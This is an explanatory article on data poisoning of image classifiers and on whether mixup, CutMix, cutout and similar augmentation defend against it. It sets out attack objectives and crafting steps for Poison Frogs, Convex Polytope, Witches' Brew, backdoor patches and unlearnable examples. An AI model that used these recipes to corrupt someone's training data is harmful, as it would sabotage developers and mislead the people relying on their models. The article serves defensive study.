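# Data augmentation and input mixing as defenses against data poisoning

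## What is data poisoning, and what does augmentation do to training data?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. An attacker can do this without touching the model, by leaving altered images where a developer will collect them. Developers scrape images from the web, take datasets from third parties and gather what their users upload, and a set of a million images is too large for anyone to inspect closely. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of companies in which practitioners ranked poisoning as the most serious attack on machine-learning systems.

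Data augmentation changes each image at random every time a training program draws it, for example by mirroring it or shifting it a few pixels. The model therefore trains on a slightly different version on every pass and has a harder time memorizing the image. Developers use augmentation because it raises accuracy on new images. Around 2020, researchers began to test whether the rougher kinds, which average images together or cut holes in them, also defend against poisoning. They guessed that these changes would disrupt an attacker's carefully placed pixels.

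Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A smaller body of work covers image-text models such as CLIP. The experiments rely heavily on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet, the larger and more realistic alternative, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

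### The attacker moves first

A neural network $F$ turns an image $x$ into a score for each class, using a long list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly those scores fit the label $y$, and training is a search for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $N$ training images. The attacker can change $P$ of those images, usually fewer than 1% of them, by adding a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to image $i$. Geiping and colleagues write the attacker's task as a two-level optimization (the literature also says "bilevel"):

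$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^{\text{target}}_j, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}_j\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\, y_i\big).$$

The part after "where" is the victim's ordinary training run. The victim minimizes the average loss on the images it receives (the *training loss*), which produces parameters $\theta(\Delta)$ that depend on the perturbations. The part before "where" is the *adversarial loss*, which the attacker wants to be low. It is low when the trained model gives the target images the attacker's chosen wrong labels $y^{\text{adv}}$. The set $\mathcal{C}$ defines the attacker's limits. $\Delta_i$ must be zero for every image outside the $P$ poisoned ones, and no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget.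 Researchers state budgets on the usual 0 to 255 colour scale, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 steps, which is hard to see.

The attacker commits to $\Delta$ before training starts and cannot intervene afterwards. The victim then picks the random starting parameters, the order of the images and the augmentation.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network. To find out how one pixel of one poisoned image affects the attacker's score, the attacker would have to differentiate through every step of the victim's training. Researchers have done that for small models such as support vector machines, but for deep networks they approximate. *MetaPoison* (2020) simulates a couple of training steps and differentiates through those alone. This works but takes a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues put one attack at roughly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training,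 where an epoch is one pass through the dataset.

Their own attack, Witches' Brew, gets the cost down to about one epoch with a shortcut. If the attacker could simply insert the target image with the wrong label into the training set, the victim's training would do the rest. The attacker cannot do that, but can build poisons that push the parameters in the same direction. Take one clean, already trained network (a surrogate for the victim's model, which the attacker never sees) and hold its parameters fixed. Let $g_{\text{target}}$ be the gradient, with respect to $\theta$, of the loss on the mislabelled target, and $g_{\text{poison}}$ the summed gradient of the loss on the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to minimize

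$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{target}},\, g_{\text{poison}} \rangle}{\|g_{\text{target}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|}.$$

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions. As it approaches zero, each ordinary training step on the poisons also lowers the adversarial loss. The alignment strictly holds only for the surrogate, so the attacker has to hope it carries over to a network with different starting parameters.

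### Three goals, and how to score them

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) divides poisoning by aim into integrity attacks, which make a model misbehave in a specific way, and availability attacks, which reduce its overall usefulness. Targeted poisons and backdoors are integrity attacks. Unlearnable examples are availability attacks, although people usually make them for sympathetic reasons.

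Suppose an airport trains a classifier on images of luggage, and a smuggler wants one particular suitcase to pass as safe. The smuggler slightly alters a few training images of harmless bags, which a human checker correctly labels "safe". The trained classifier does well on its validation data but fails on that one suitcase. Geiping and colleagues use this example to illustrate a *targeted clean-label poison*. The attack is targeted because it aims at chosen test images, which stay unmodified, and clean-label because the training labels still look right to a person. In their ImageNet demonstration, the poisoned images showed Labrador retrievers, the target was a photograph of an otter, and the attacker changed 0.1% of the training data by at most 8 steps per colour value.

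Zhu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that overall accuracy does not reveal such an attack, because the model misclassifies the target but behaves normally on nearly everything else. Researchers therefore run repeated trials. In each one, they pick a random target and a random wrong label, craft the poisons, train a new model and check which label it gives the target. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model gives the attacker's label. Each trial needs its own training run, so the number of trials is small, often 20. With 20 trials, each one accounts for five percentage points, and a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 30% and 70%.

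A *backdoor* works through a trigger. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) paste a patch of 4 × 4 pixels into CIFAR-10 training images of one class. If that class is "truck", a network trained on the patched images may learn to associate the patch with that label, and the attacker can then paste the patch onto a deer to have it classified as a truck. Unlike a targeted poison, a backdoor can be used on any image, but the attacker must also be able to alter the input at test time. A simple patch also spares the attacker the hard optimization above, because a fixed rule supplies $\Delta$. The attack success rate is the share of patched test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class. One trained model can be tested on many such images. Researchers also report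 clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified test images, because a backdoor that greatly reduced it would soon be noticed.

With *unlearnable examples* the sympathies change sides. Someone posts a selfie and does not want a company to train a face recognizer on it. Before uploading, this data owner adds a faint perturbation that should make the photograph useless for training while leaving it fit for a profile page. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, compute the perturbation by solving

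$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f'(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big],$$

where $f'$ is a surrogate model with parameters $\theta$ and $\delta$ is the perturbation, with a budget of 8/255. Both minimizations push the loss down. This looks backwards for an attempt to ruin a model, and it is the opposite of an adversarial perturbation, which raises the loss. The reasoning is that a network learns from its errors, so an image on which the error is already near zero teaches it almost nothing. The owner can compute a separate perturbation for each image (sample-wise noise) or one for all images of a class (class-wise noise), but gets a single chance, at upload, and has no influence on the training that follows.

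In this setting, the data owner succeeds when the trained model has *low* accuracy on clean test images. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on CIFAR-10. It reached 94.77% test accuracy when trained on clean images and 19.93% when every training image had sample-wise noise. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. If a trainer uses augmentation to bring accuracy back to 90%, the protection has failed. Tables in this literature are easy to misread because low accuracy counts as success, and the vocabulary adds to the confusion. Huang and colleagues call the data owner the "defender", but someone defending a training pipeline would call the same person the attacker. The terms "data owner" and "trainer" avoid this ambiguity.

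### From scratch, or on top of a pretrained model

The difficulty of a poisoning attack depends a good deal on how the victim trains the model. Training *from scratch* starts with random parameters and learns all of them from the possibly poisoned data. *Fine-tuning* starts with a network already trained on other data and adapts it to the new task, sometimes by retraining only the last layer. Retraining only the last layer leaves the rest of the network, the feature extractor, fixed, so an attacker who knows the feature extractor can calculate exactly how it will represent a poisoned image.

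Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) exploited this in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They perturbed a training image until its internal representation nearly matched the target's, a technique that later papers call feature collision. The retrained last layer then assigns the poison to its labeled class, and the target with it. One poisoned image was enough when the victim retrained only the last layer. When the victim trained the whole network, they needed about 50 and had to superimpose a faint copy of the target on each, because the representation changes during training and a collision computed in advance may not last. Geiping and colleagues report that feature-collision attacks are much less effective against networks trained from scratch. *MetaPoison* was the first clean-label attack to succeed against such networks. Stopping an attack in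 one of these settings is therefore only weak evidence that a defense works in the other.

### What augmentation changes

In the two-level problem, augmentation belongs to the victim. The trainer leaves the stored dataset alone and replaces the training loss with an average over random alterations $A$:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{A}\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(A(x_i + \Delta_i), \theta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big).$$

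Training draws a new $A$ on each pass, so the network rarely receives the poisoned image as the attacker made it. When $A$ mixes images, it also takes the partner images as input. The label $\tilde{y}_i$ is the original label in some methods and a blend of labels in others. Below, $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image and $y$ is a one-hot label, a list with a 1 at the correct class and 0 everywhere else.

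Flips and crops are the usual baseline. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, give the standard recipe for CIFAR-10: add a border of 4 black pixels on every side, which makes the image 40 × 40, cut out a random 32 × 32 window, and mirror the result left to right half of the time. In symbols,

$$\tilde{x} = \text{flip}^{\,b}\big(\text{crop}_{u,v}(\text{pad}_4(x))\big), \qquad \tilde{y} = y,$$

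with $b$ equal to 0 or 1 and the offsets $u, v$ anywhere from 0 to 8. That makes 81 windows and 162 versions of each image. When Borgnia and colleagues report a "baseline" against targeted poisons, they mean a model with flips and crops. Those do little as a defense, since a competent attacker already allows for them: Witches' Brew applies a random shift, crop and flip to every poisoned image at each step of the crafting.

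Mixup comes from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, who wanted better accuracy and less memorization. It averages two random training examples and their labels with the same weight:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda) x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda) y_b, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha).$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how thorough the mixing is. At $\alpha = 1$ every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Smaller values push $\lambda$ towards 0 or 1, where one image dominates, and as $\alpha$ goes to zero mixup turns back into ordinary training. The version with $k$ images, $k$ being the mixture width, is

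$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j y_j, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j = 1.$$

Zhang and colleagues tried mixing three or more images in preliminary experiments, saw no further gain in accuracy and dropped the idea. Later defenses against poisoning do mix more than two images, and "four-way mixup" can refer to either of two ways of weighting them. Borgnia and colleagues (2020) draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution that makes every combination equally likely. Their extended paper, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), *DP-InstaHide*, sets every weight to $1/k$ for $k$ images, which makes the mathematics easier.

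Cutout blanks a square of the image and leaves the label alone:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x, \qquad \tilde{y} = y,$$

where $M$ is a mask with 0 inside the square and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. DeVries and Taylor settled on a 16 × 16 square for CIFAR-10, a quarter of the picture. The centre of the square can fall on any pixel, so part of it may hang over the edge. They found that this overhang was critical to good accuracy, probably because the network needs to see some images nearly whole.

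Where cutout leaves a hole, CutMix fills it with the corresponding piece of another image. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, define it as

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_a + (\mathbf{1}-M) \odot x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda) y_b.$$

They draw $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1. For an image $W$ pixels wide and $H$ high, the box is $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ wide and $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ high, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image. The centre of the box is random here too. If the box runs over the edge, the code trims it and resets $\lambda$ to the fraction of the image that still comes from $x_a$, so the label always matches the areas.

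MaxUp is a rule for choosing among altered copies and can sit on top of any of these methods. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, generate $m$ random versions of each image and train only on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ \max_{1 \le j \le m} \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}_j, \theta) \Big].$$

Ordinary augmentation would average the loss over the copies, whereas MaxUp takes the highest. The ImageNet experiments with MaxUp used $m = 4$ and CutMix. The poisoning experiments mostly pair MaxUp with four random cutouts, so the network always trains on the cutout with the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, which follows gradients to find the worst small perturbation of each image, but MaxUp only samples a few random candidates and needs much less compute. *DP-InstaHide* states in one sentence that MaxUp picks the copy with the *lowest* loss,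 but this must be a slip, since both the original definition and the same paper's account of its own experiments use the highest.

Additive noise is the plainest of all:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \eta, \qquad \tilde{y} = y,$$

with a fresh random value in $\eta$ for every pixel. The values may follow the familiar Gaussian bell curve or, as in *DP-InstaHide*, a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. Borgnia and colleagues there treat noise as one more form of mixing, with a random point of the input space in place of a second photograph. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, does related work against unlearnable images.

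### A patched truck meets a deer

Borgnia and colleagues illustrate CutMix with a patched truck and a clean deer. The same pair can be used to compare CutMix with mixup numerically. In this example, both images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the truck carries a 4 × 4 trigger of black and white pixels in rows and columns 14 to 17, counting from 0. The truck's share of the mix is $\lambda = 0.75$.

Mixup multiplies every truck value by 0.75, every deer value by 0.25, and adds them. For CutMix, $\sqrt{1-0.75} = 0.5$, so the box is 16 pixels wide and 16 high. Suppose it lands on columns 0 to 15 and rows 8 to 23. Those 256 pixels now come from the deer and the other 768 from the truck. The box covers the left half of the trigger. With some invented grey values on the scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the results are:

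| Pixel | Truck | Deer | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White trigger pixel, right half | 255 | 95 | 215 | 255 |
| Black trigger pixel, right half | 0 | 95 | 24 | 0 |
| White trigger pixel, left half | 255 | 95 | 215 | 95 |
| Truck's side panel, outside the box | 120 | 80 | 110 | 120 |
| Truck's side panel, inside the box | 120 | 80 | 110 | 80 |

Either way, the label is 0.75 for "truck", 0.25 for "deer" and 0 for the other eight classes. The usual cross-entropy loss is then $-0.75 \log p_{\text{truck}} - 0.25 \log p_{\text{deer}}$, where $p_{\text{truck}}$ and $p_{\text{deer}}$ are the probabilities the network gives to those classes. The loss is lowest when the network gives 75% to truck and 25% to deer.

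Mixup keeps all 16 of the trigger's pixels but reduces the contrast between black and white from 255 steps to 191, three quarters of the original. CutMix here leaves eight of the pixels untouched and replaces the other eight, but the result depends on where the box lands. For a box of this size and a trigger near the middle of the picture, the box misses the trigger about 61% of the time, cuts into it 25% of the time and covers it completely 14% of the time. The CutMix label depends only on the area of the box, so a truck that has lost its whole trigger is still labeled 0.75 truck. If mixup instead combined the truck with three clean images of other classes at equal weights, the trigger would keep a quarter of its contrast and the label would be 0.25 truck.

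### Empirical and certified defenses

An *empirical* defense has held up against the attacks tried so far. The evidence for it is a table of success rates for specific attacks, budgets and datasets. Somebody may later design a stronger attack, particularly an adaptive one, which takes the defense into account from the start. This has happened to filtering defenses, which look for training images with unusual internal representations and delete or relabel them. *DP-InstaHide* cites work in which attackers built poisons that circumvent the detection.

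A *certified* defense comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits, known or unknown, can change the result. One way to get such a proof is to divide the training set into, say, 100 fixed groups, train a separate classifier on each, and let them vote. An altered image can affect only the classifier whose group contains it. If "deer" beats "truck" by 70 votes to 30, an attacker who alters 19 images can at worst reduce the lead to 51 to 49, so "deer" still wins. However, each classifier is weaker because it trains on only a hundredth of the data, and proofs of this kind tend to cover only small numbers of altered images. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can influence the outcome, can also provide a guarantee.

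Flips, crops, mixup, CutMix, cutout and MaxUp on their own are all empirical defenses, while additive noise can be certified under some conditions. Wang and Luan list mixup and CutMix among the defenses that act during training and credit them with diluting triggers, but judge most defenses of this kind largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoor attacks. This judgment deserves some caution when applied to augmentation. One of the two works they cite for it, *Witches' Brew*, first appeared two months before Borgnia and colleagues published their tests of mixup against it. Wang and Luan also explain the ineffectiveness by saying that such poisons look statistically normal and evade anomaly detectors. This is a problem for filters, but mixup and CutMix don't rely on detection because they treat every image alike, poisoned or clean.

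## Why would mixing or distorting inputs weaken a poison?

Mixup and CutMix leave every poisoned image in the training set, so if they help, the network must be learning something different from those images. Five explanations recur in the literature. Mixing may dilute the perturbation, cutting may destroy the trigger, patch-free images of a class may help the network learn better features, smoother decision boundaries may prevent a targeted error, and the attacker may have prepared for a different kind of training. Several of these can be true at once. Researchers mostly offered them alongside the results they explain, so fitting those results is weak evidence, and testing each explanation's other predictions is more useful.

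### Dilution

In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues hypothesize that poisoning relies on a small subset of modified images, which lose their effect when training mixes them with others that are probably clean. In their targeted-poison experiments on CIFAR-10, the attacker alters 1% of the images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. If the trainer averages $k$ random images with equal weights, a mixture contains at least one poisoned image with probability $1-0.99^k$. If it contains only one, averaging shrinks that image's perturbation to $1/k$ of its original size.

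| Images per mixture | Training inputs containing a poison | Perturbation of a lone poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 16/255 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 8/255 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4/255 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 2/255 |

With four-way mixing, about four times as many inputs contain a poison, each at a quarter of the strength, so the total amount of perturbation in training stays roughly the same. Dilution therefore protects only if the effect of a perturbation shrinks faster than the perturbation itself. If the effect grew with the square of the perturbation, for instance, the total effect would fall to a quarter.

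Equal weights are also the favourable case. With the random weights that Borgnia and colleagues used in 2020, a poison makes up more than half of a four-way mixture one time in eight, and more than half of a two-way mixture every second time. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, proved a result that shows how mild two-way mixing is. Training with mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on altered examples,

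$$x_i \;\to\; \bar{x} + \bar{t}\,(x_i - \bar{x}) + \delta_i, \qquad y_i \;\to\; \bar{y} + \bar{t}\,(y_i - \bar{y}) + \epsilon_i,$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average image and label of the dataset, $\bar{t}$ is the average share of the dominant image in a mixture, and $\delta_i$ and $\epsilon_i$ are random disturbances that average to zero. At the common setting $\alpha = 1$, $\bar{t}$ is 0.75. A poison's 16 steps therefore shrink to 12 on average, though the network now has to find them under the random remains of a second image. If two-way mixup stops an attack, dilution is unlikely to be the whole reason.

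### Cutting the trigger apart

CutMix can remove a small trigger entirely. Borgnia and colleagues suggested in 2020 that this is why CutMix defended against backdoors better than mixup. In the example of the patched truck and the deer, the rectangle may remove all, part or none of the trigger, with chances that depend on the rectangle's size and the trigger's position.

| Rectangle | Trigger in the middle: whole | gone | Trigger in a corner: whole | gone |
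|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 86% | 2% | 94% | 2% |
| 16 × 16 | 61% | 14% | 86% | 6% |
| 24 × 24 | 23% | 39% | 75% | 14% |
| All sizes, as CutMix draws them | 35% | 35% | 78% | 12% |

When a rectangle from the truck image is pasted onto the deer image, the trigger is copied intact only if the rectangle covers all of it, and is lost if the rectangle misses it. This is the opposite of what happens when the truck image receives the rectangle, where covering the trigger removes it and missing it leaves it whole.

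Cutting rectangles out of images often leaves the trigger intact. In the *DP-InstaHide* backdoor experiments, training lasted 80 epochs and each image had its trigger patch in a random place. Even a trigger in the middle, where rectangles hit it most often, would reach the network whole about 28 times per image. Ordinary training needs far fewer intact exposures to learn a bold, regular pattern, so cutting probably matters more for its effect on the label than for the pixels it removes.

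### Broken shortcuts

Suppose the attacker patches every truck in the training set. The patch alone then identifies the class, so the network can fit the truck labels without learning what a truck looks like. *DP-InstaHide* reports that clean accuracy fell to 85.0% in this setting and recovered to 94.2% with CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues attribute the recovery to the many patch-free mixtures that CutMix produces. Such a mixture still has a partial truck label, so a network that relies on the patch gets it wrong and has to learn other features.

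Mixup never creates this conflict, because it fades the patch and the truck's label by the same factor. A network that only measured the patch's contrast would get the truck's share right in every mixture. Clean accuracy with mixup was 85.3%, practically the same as without it.

Experiments unrelated to poisoning give some independent support for this difference. Yun and colleagues tested how well the image regions that drive a classifier's decision match the object's position. On a dataset of bird photographs, a ResNet-50 located the bird correctly 49.4% of the time after ordinary training, 49.3% with mixup, 52.8% with cutout and 54.8% with CutMix. They concluded that CutMix makes a classifier use a wider set of cues and that mixup tends to narrow its focus to small regions, which could include a poisoner's patch.

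In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) prove results for a simplified setting in which each image consists of a few patches. One patch contains a feature that indicates the class, another contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak noise. Some features are common and others are rare. With ordinary training, a two-layer network learns the common features but memorizes the noise in images with rare ones. Cutout sometimes removes the strong noise, which lets the network also learn some of the rarer features. CutMix makes the network respond almost uniformly to all patches, so it learns every feature.

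A backdoor trigger goes together with the label, unlike the noise in this model, so the result doesn't prove that CutMix defeats backdoors. The trigger is more like a very common feature, and a network that learns all features evenly would learn it too. At best, the trigger would then be one clue among many, and the deer's other features would outweigh it at test time. Even this is an extrapolation, because Oh and Yun don't study poisons and each image in their model has only one true feature.

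*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023), however, shows that in a similar model, mixup ties the learning of rare features to that of common ones, so the rare ones catch up. This is useful when the rare feature is a black cow among brown ones, but the same effect could help a backdoor whose trigger appears on 1% of the images.

### Smoother decision boundaries

A targeted poison has no trigger, so mixing can't weaken it by cutting one up. Borgnia and colleagues describe the poison's result as a "gerrymandered" decision boundary, with a small pocket of the wrong class around the target, surrounded by images the network classifies correctly. Mixup trains the network to make predictions that change linearly from one training image to the next, and they conjecture that this smooths out such pockets.

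The original mixup experiments give some indirect support to the idea that mixing weakens a poison. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues evaluated networks at points between pairs of training images. The network trained with mixup predicted a class that belonged to neither image less often than the network trained without it, and its output changed less steeply. They also replaced half of the training labels with random ones. An ordinary network memorized practically all of the wrong labels and ended with a test error of 44.6%. With mixup at $\alpha = 32$, where nearly every mixture is close to half and half, the network reproduced only about 14% of the wrong labels and the test error was 12.7%. Mixup evidently makes mislabelled images hard to learn, and the Witches' Brew attack is designed to imitate the effect of a single such image. However, an attacker coordinates hundreds of poisons to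 push the network toward the same error, which random wrong labels do not do.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, worked out the mathematics of the smoothing. They expanded the mixup loss to second order and found the ordinary loss plus three penalties:

$$L^{\text{mix}} \approx L^{\text{std}} + \mathcal{R}_1 + \mathcal{R}_2 + \mathcal{R}_3.$$

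$\mathcal{R}_1$ depends on the slope of the network's output towards the average image, and $\mathcal{R}_3$ on its curvature, which is zero almost everywhere for networks built from the usual piecewise-linear units. The easiest to interpret is

$$\mathcal{R}_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h''(f(x_i))\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}(r-x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the network's score in a two-class problem, $\nabla f$ is its slope with respect to the pixels, and $r$ is a random training image. The squared term measures how steeply the score changes from image $i$ towards image $r$. The factor $h''$ comes from the loss and is largest where the network is undecided, so the penalty falls mainly on steep slopes near a decision boundary. The expectation in front is taken over the mixing distribution, reweighted towards large $\lambda$. This expectation equals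 1/6 at $\alpha = 1$, goes to zero as mixup approaches ordinary training, and approaches 1/4 as all mixtures become half and half.

From this they derive a robustness result. For a network that already classifies its training images correctly, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate loss under the worst perturbation of size

$$\varepsilon_{\text{mix}} = R \, c_x \, \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda],$$

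where $c_x$ is a lower bound on the typical size of an input value and $R$ is the smallest cosine, in absolute value, between any training image and the slope at that image. Pushing the mixup loss down therefore also pushes down the loss under small attacks. The guaranteed size can be tiny. In a toy network trained on 100 points, $R$ rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training. With $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda] = 1/3$, that gives about 2% of $c_x$.

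However, the theorem covers perturbations to the *test* inputs of a finished network, whereas a poisoner changes the network itself. The proof does not limit how far poisons can move the parameters, and the penalties apply to a poisoned dataset just as they would to a clean one. $\mathcal{R}_2$ also smooths the network only in directions in which training images differ. A faint artificial pattern may lie mostly outside those directions, and a target image need not lie near a line between two training images.

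Mixup offers only weak protection even against test-time attacks. Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim protection only against small perturbations, typically the kind an attacker computes in a single step. In the 2017 ImageNet experiments, a one-step attack with full access to the network produced an error rate of 75.2% with mixup and 90.7% without. When the attacker took ten steps, the rates were 99.6% and 99.9%. The regularization theory makes the smoothing explanation plausible but doesn't establish that mixup removes the pockets.

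### Training that the attacker did not simulate

The least flattering explanation is that augmentation protects mainly because the attacker didn't expect it. An optimized poison fits a particular simulated training process. For a small perturbation $\Delta_i$, its contribution to a training step is approximately

$$\big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i)\big]\,\Delta_i,$$

where the bracket describes how each pixel of the original image affects the update of the parameters. The attacker chooses $\Delta_i$ to suit that bracket. With equal $k$-way mixing, the contribution becomes

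$$\tfrac{1}{k}\big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})\big]\,\Delta_i .$$

The poison appears $k$ times as often, which offsets the factor $1/k$. But the bracketed term is now computed for a blend of several pictures with a blended label, so the attacker's pixels may no longer push the parameters in the intended direction. This would explain how mixing can weaken a poison without reducing its total dose.

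Borgnia and colleagues tested whether the protection came from a mismatch between the surrogate's and victim's training by letting the attacker train the surrogate model with the victim's augmentation. Against four-way mixup, this raised the attack's success rate from 5% to 55% in 20 trials, so a good part of the protection had come from the mismatch. CutMix's protection did not collapse in this way. The paper's stronger explanation for the difference is that mixup, unlike CutMix, always leaves the whole perturbation in the picture. Its other explanation, that the attacker doesn't know where CutMix's rectangle will fall, is weaker because the attacker doesn't know mixup's partner images either. The attacker adapted only the surrogate's training, so some of the remaining protection could still come from other mismatches.

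### Predictions that experiments can check

The explanations come apart under the right experiments:

- If the attacker patches every image of a class, mixup should fail and CutMix should still work. If the attacker patches only a tenth of the class, mixup should help, because the network already has patch-free examples to learn from. *DP-InstaHide* reports this pattern.
- CutMix should do better against a patch than against a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, since no rectangle short of the full image removes all of it. If it stops both equally well, cutting the trigger apart isn't the main reason.
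- A fixed patch involves no simulated training, so mismatch can't explain any protection against it. Against optimized poisons, mismatch predicts that an attacker who simulates the mixing fully will recover, while dilution predicts that wider mixtures keep helping even then.
- If a data owner perturbs the entire training set, as with unlearnable examples, there are no clean images to dilute with. When all images of a class share one perturbation, mixup also keeps it in step with the label, exactly as it does with a patch on every truck. Mixup should be a weak remedy there.
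- If smoothing is what stops targeted poisons, the pockets should be measurable. One could follow a network's predictions from the target image to its nearest training images, with and without mixup, and see whether the wrong class shrinks to nothing. Borgnia and colleagues inferred the pockets from success rates and did not map them.

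## How well does input mixing stop targeted clean-label poisons?

Input mixing greatly weakens some targeted poisons but is much less effective against others, even when the attacker hasn't prepared for it. Borgnia and colleagues tested it in 2020 and 2021 against the Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope and Witches' Brew attacks. The poisoned images affect the network differently in each attack.

### Poison Frogs copies the target's features

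Poison Frogs is the feature-collision attack from the first section. Suppose the attacker wants the trained network to call a photograph of a bird a dog. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an image $x$, the list of numbers that the last layer receives. For the target $t$ and an ordinary dog picture $b$, Shafahi and colleagues compute the poison $p$ as

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2.$$

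The algorithm alternates between changing the pixels a little to bring the features closer to the target's and pulling the image back towards $b$. The setting $\beta$ controls the strength of the pull.

When the victim retrains only the last layer of a network that tells dogs from fish, the decision boundary has to move to put the poison on the dog side, and the target ends up there too. In one such network, a single poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, and the attack worked on all 1,099 targets. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, which helped the attack because the layer could fit every image perfectly, including the poison.

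If the victim retrains all the layers, the boundary hardly moves. The earlier layers change instead, and the poison's features move back toward those of the other dogs while the target's features stay close to those of the birds. Even with the 50 blended poisons described earlier, the model classified a bird as a dog only about 60% of the time.

### Convex Polytope surrounds the target

Features that match on the attacker's surrogate may not match on the victim's network. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask for less. Their poisons $p_1, \dots, p_k$ only have to surround the target, which means that its features are a weighted average of theirs:

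$$\phi(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, \phi(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1.$$

If the target is a weighted average of the poisons, every linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to "ship" also assigns the target to "ship". This is because the classifier's score for "ship" minus its score for any other class is, at the target, the same weighted average of the differences at the poisons. Those differences are all positive, so their average is positive too. Conversely, if the target lies outside the region that the poisons span, some linear classifier separates it from them.

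The attacker can't compute the victim's features, so the poisons have to surround the target in $m$ surrogate networks at once. The attacker minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(t) - \sum_j c_j^{(i)} \phi^{(i)}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(t)\|^2},$$

where each surrogate $i$ may have its own weights $c^{(i)}$. The algorithm finds the best weights for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the pixels, clips them to the perturbation budget and repeats this up to 4,000 times.

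Zhu and colleagues used five poisoned ship images to get a frog classified as a ship, with a perturbation limit of 25.5/255 and a victim who retrained only the last layer on 500 images. The attack succeeded about half the time or more against most victim networks, while feature collision never succeeded more than half the time. When the victim retrained the whole network, the attack almost always failed until Zhu and colleagues made the poisons surround the target at several layers of the surrogate networks. A successor, *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), reports a success rate about 50% higher than theirs against some victim networks.

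### Witches' Brew imitates a mislabelled target

Witches' Brew doesn't need the target and the poisons to have similar features. The attacker makes the poisons' training gradient point the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled target, using the cosine objective $\mathcal{B}$ from the first section. Geiping and colleagues carry this out as follows:

1. Choose the images to poison from the class that the target should be mistaken for. With a 1% budget on CIFAR-10, that is 500 of the class's 5,000 images.
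2. Start with random perturbations inside the budget.
3. Shift, crop and perhaps mirror each poisoned image at random, measure $\mathcal{B}$, adjust the pixels to reduce it and clip them to the budget. Do this 250 times.
4. Repeat the process from eight random starts and keep the poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

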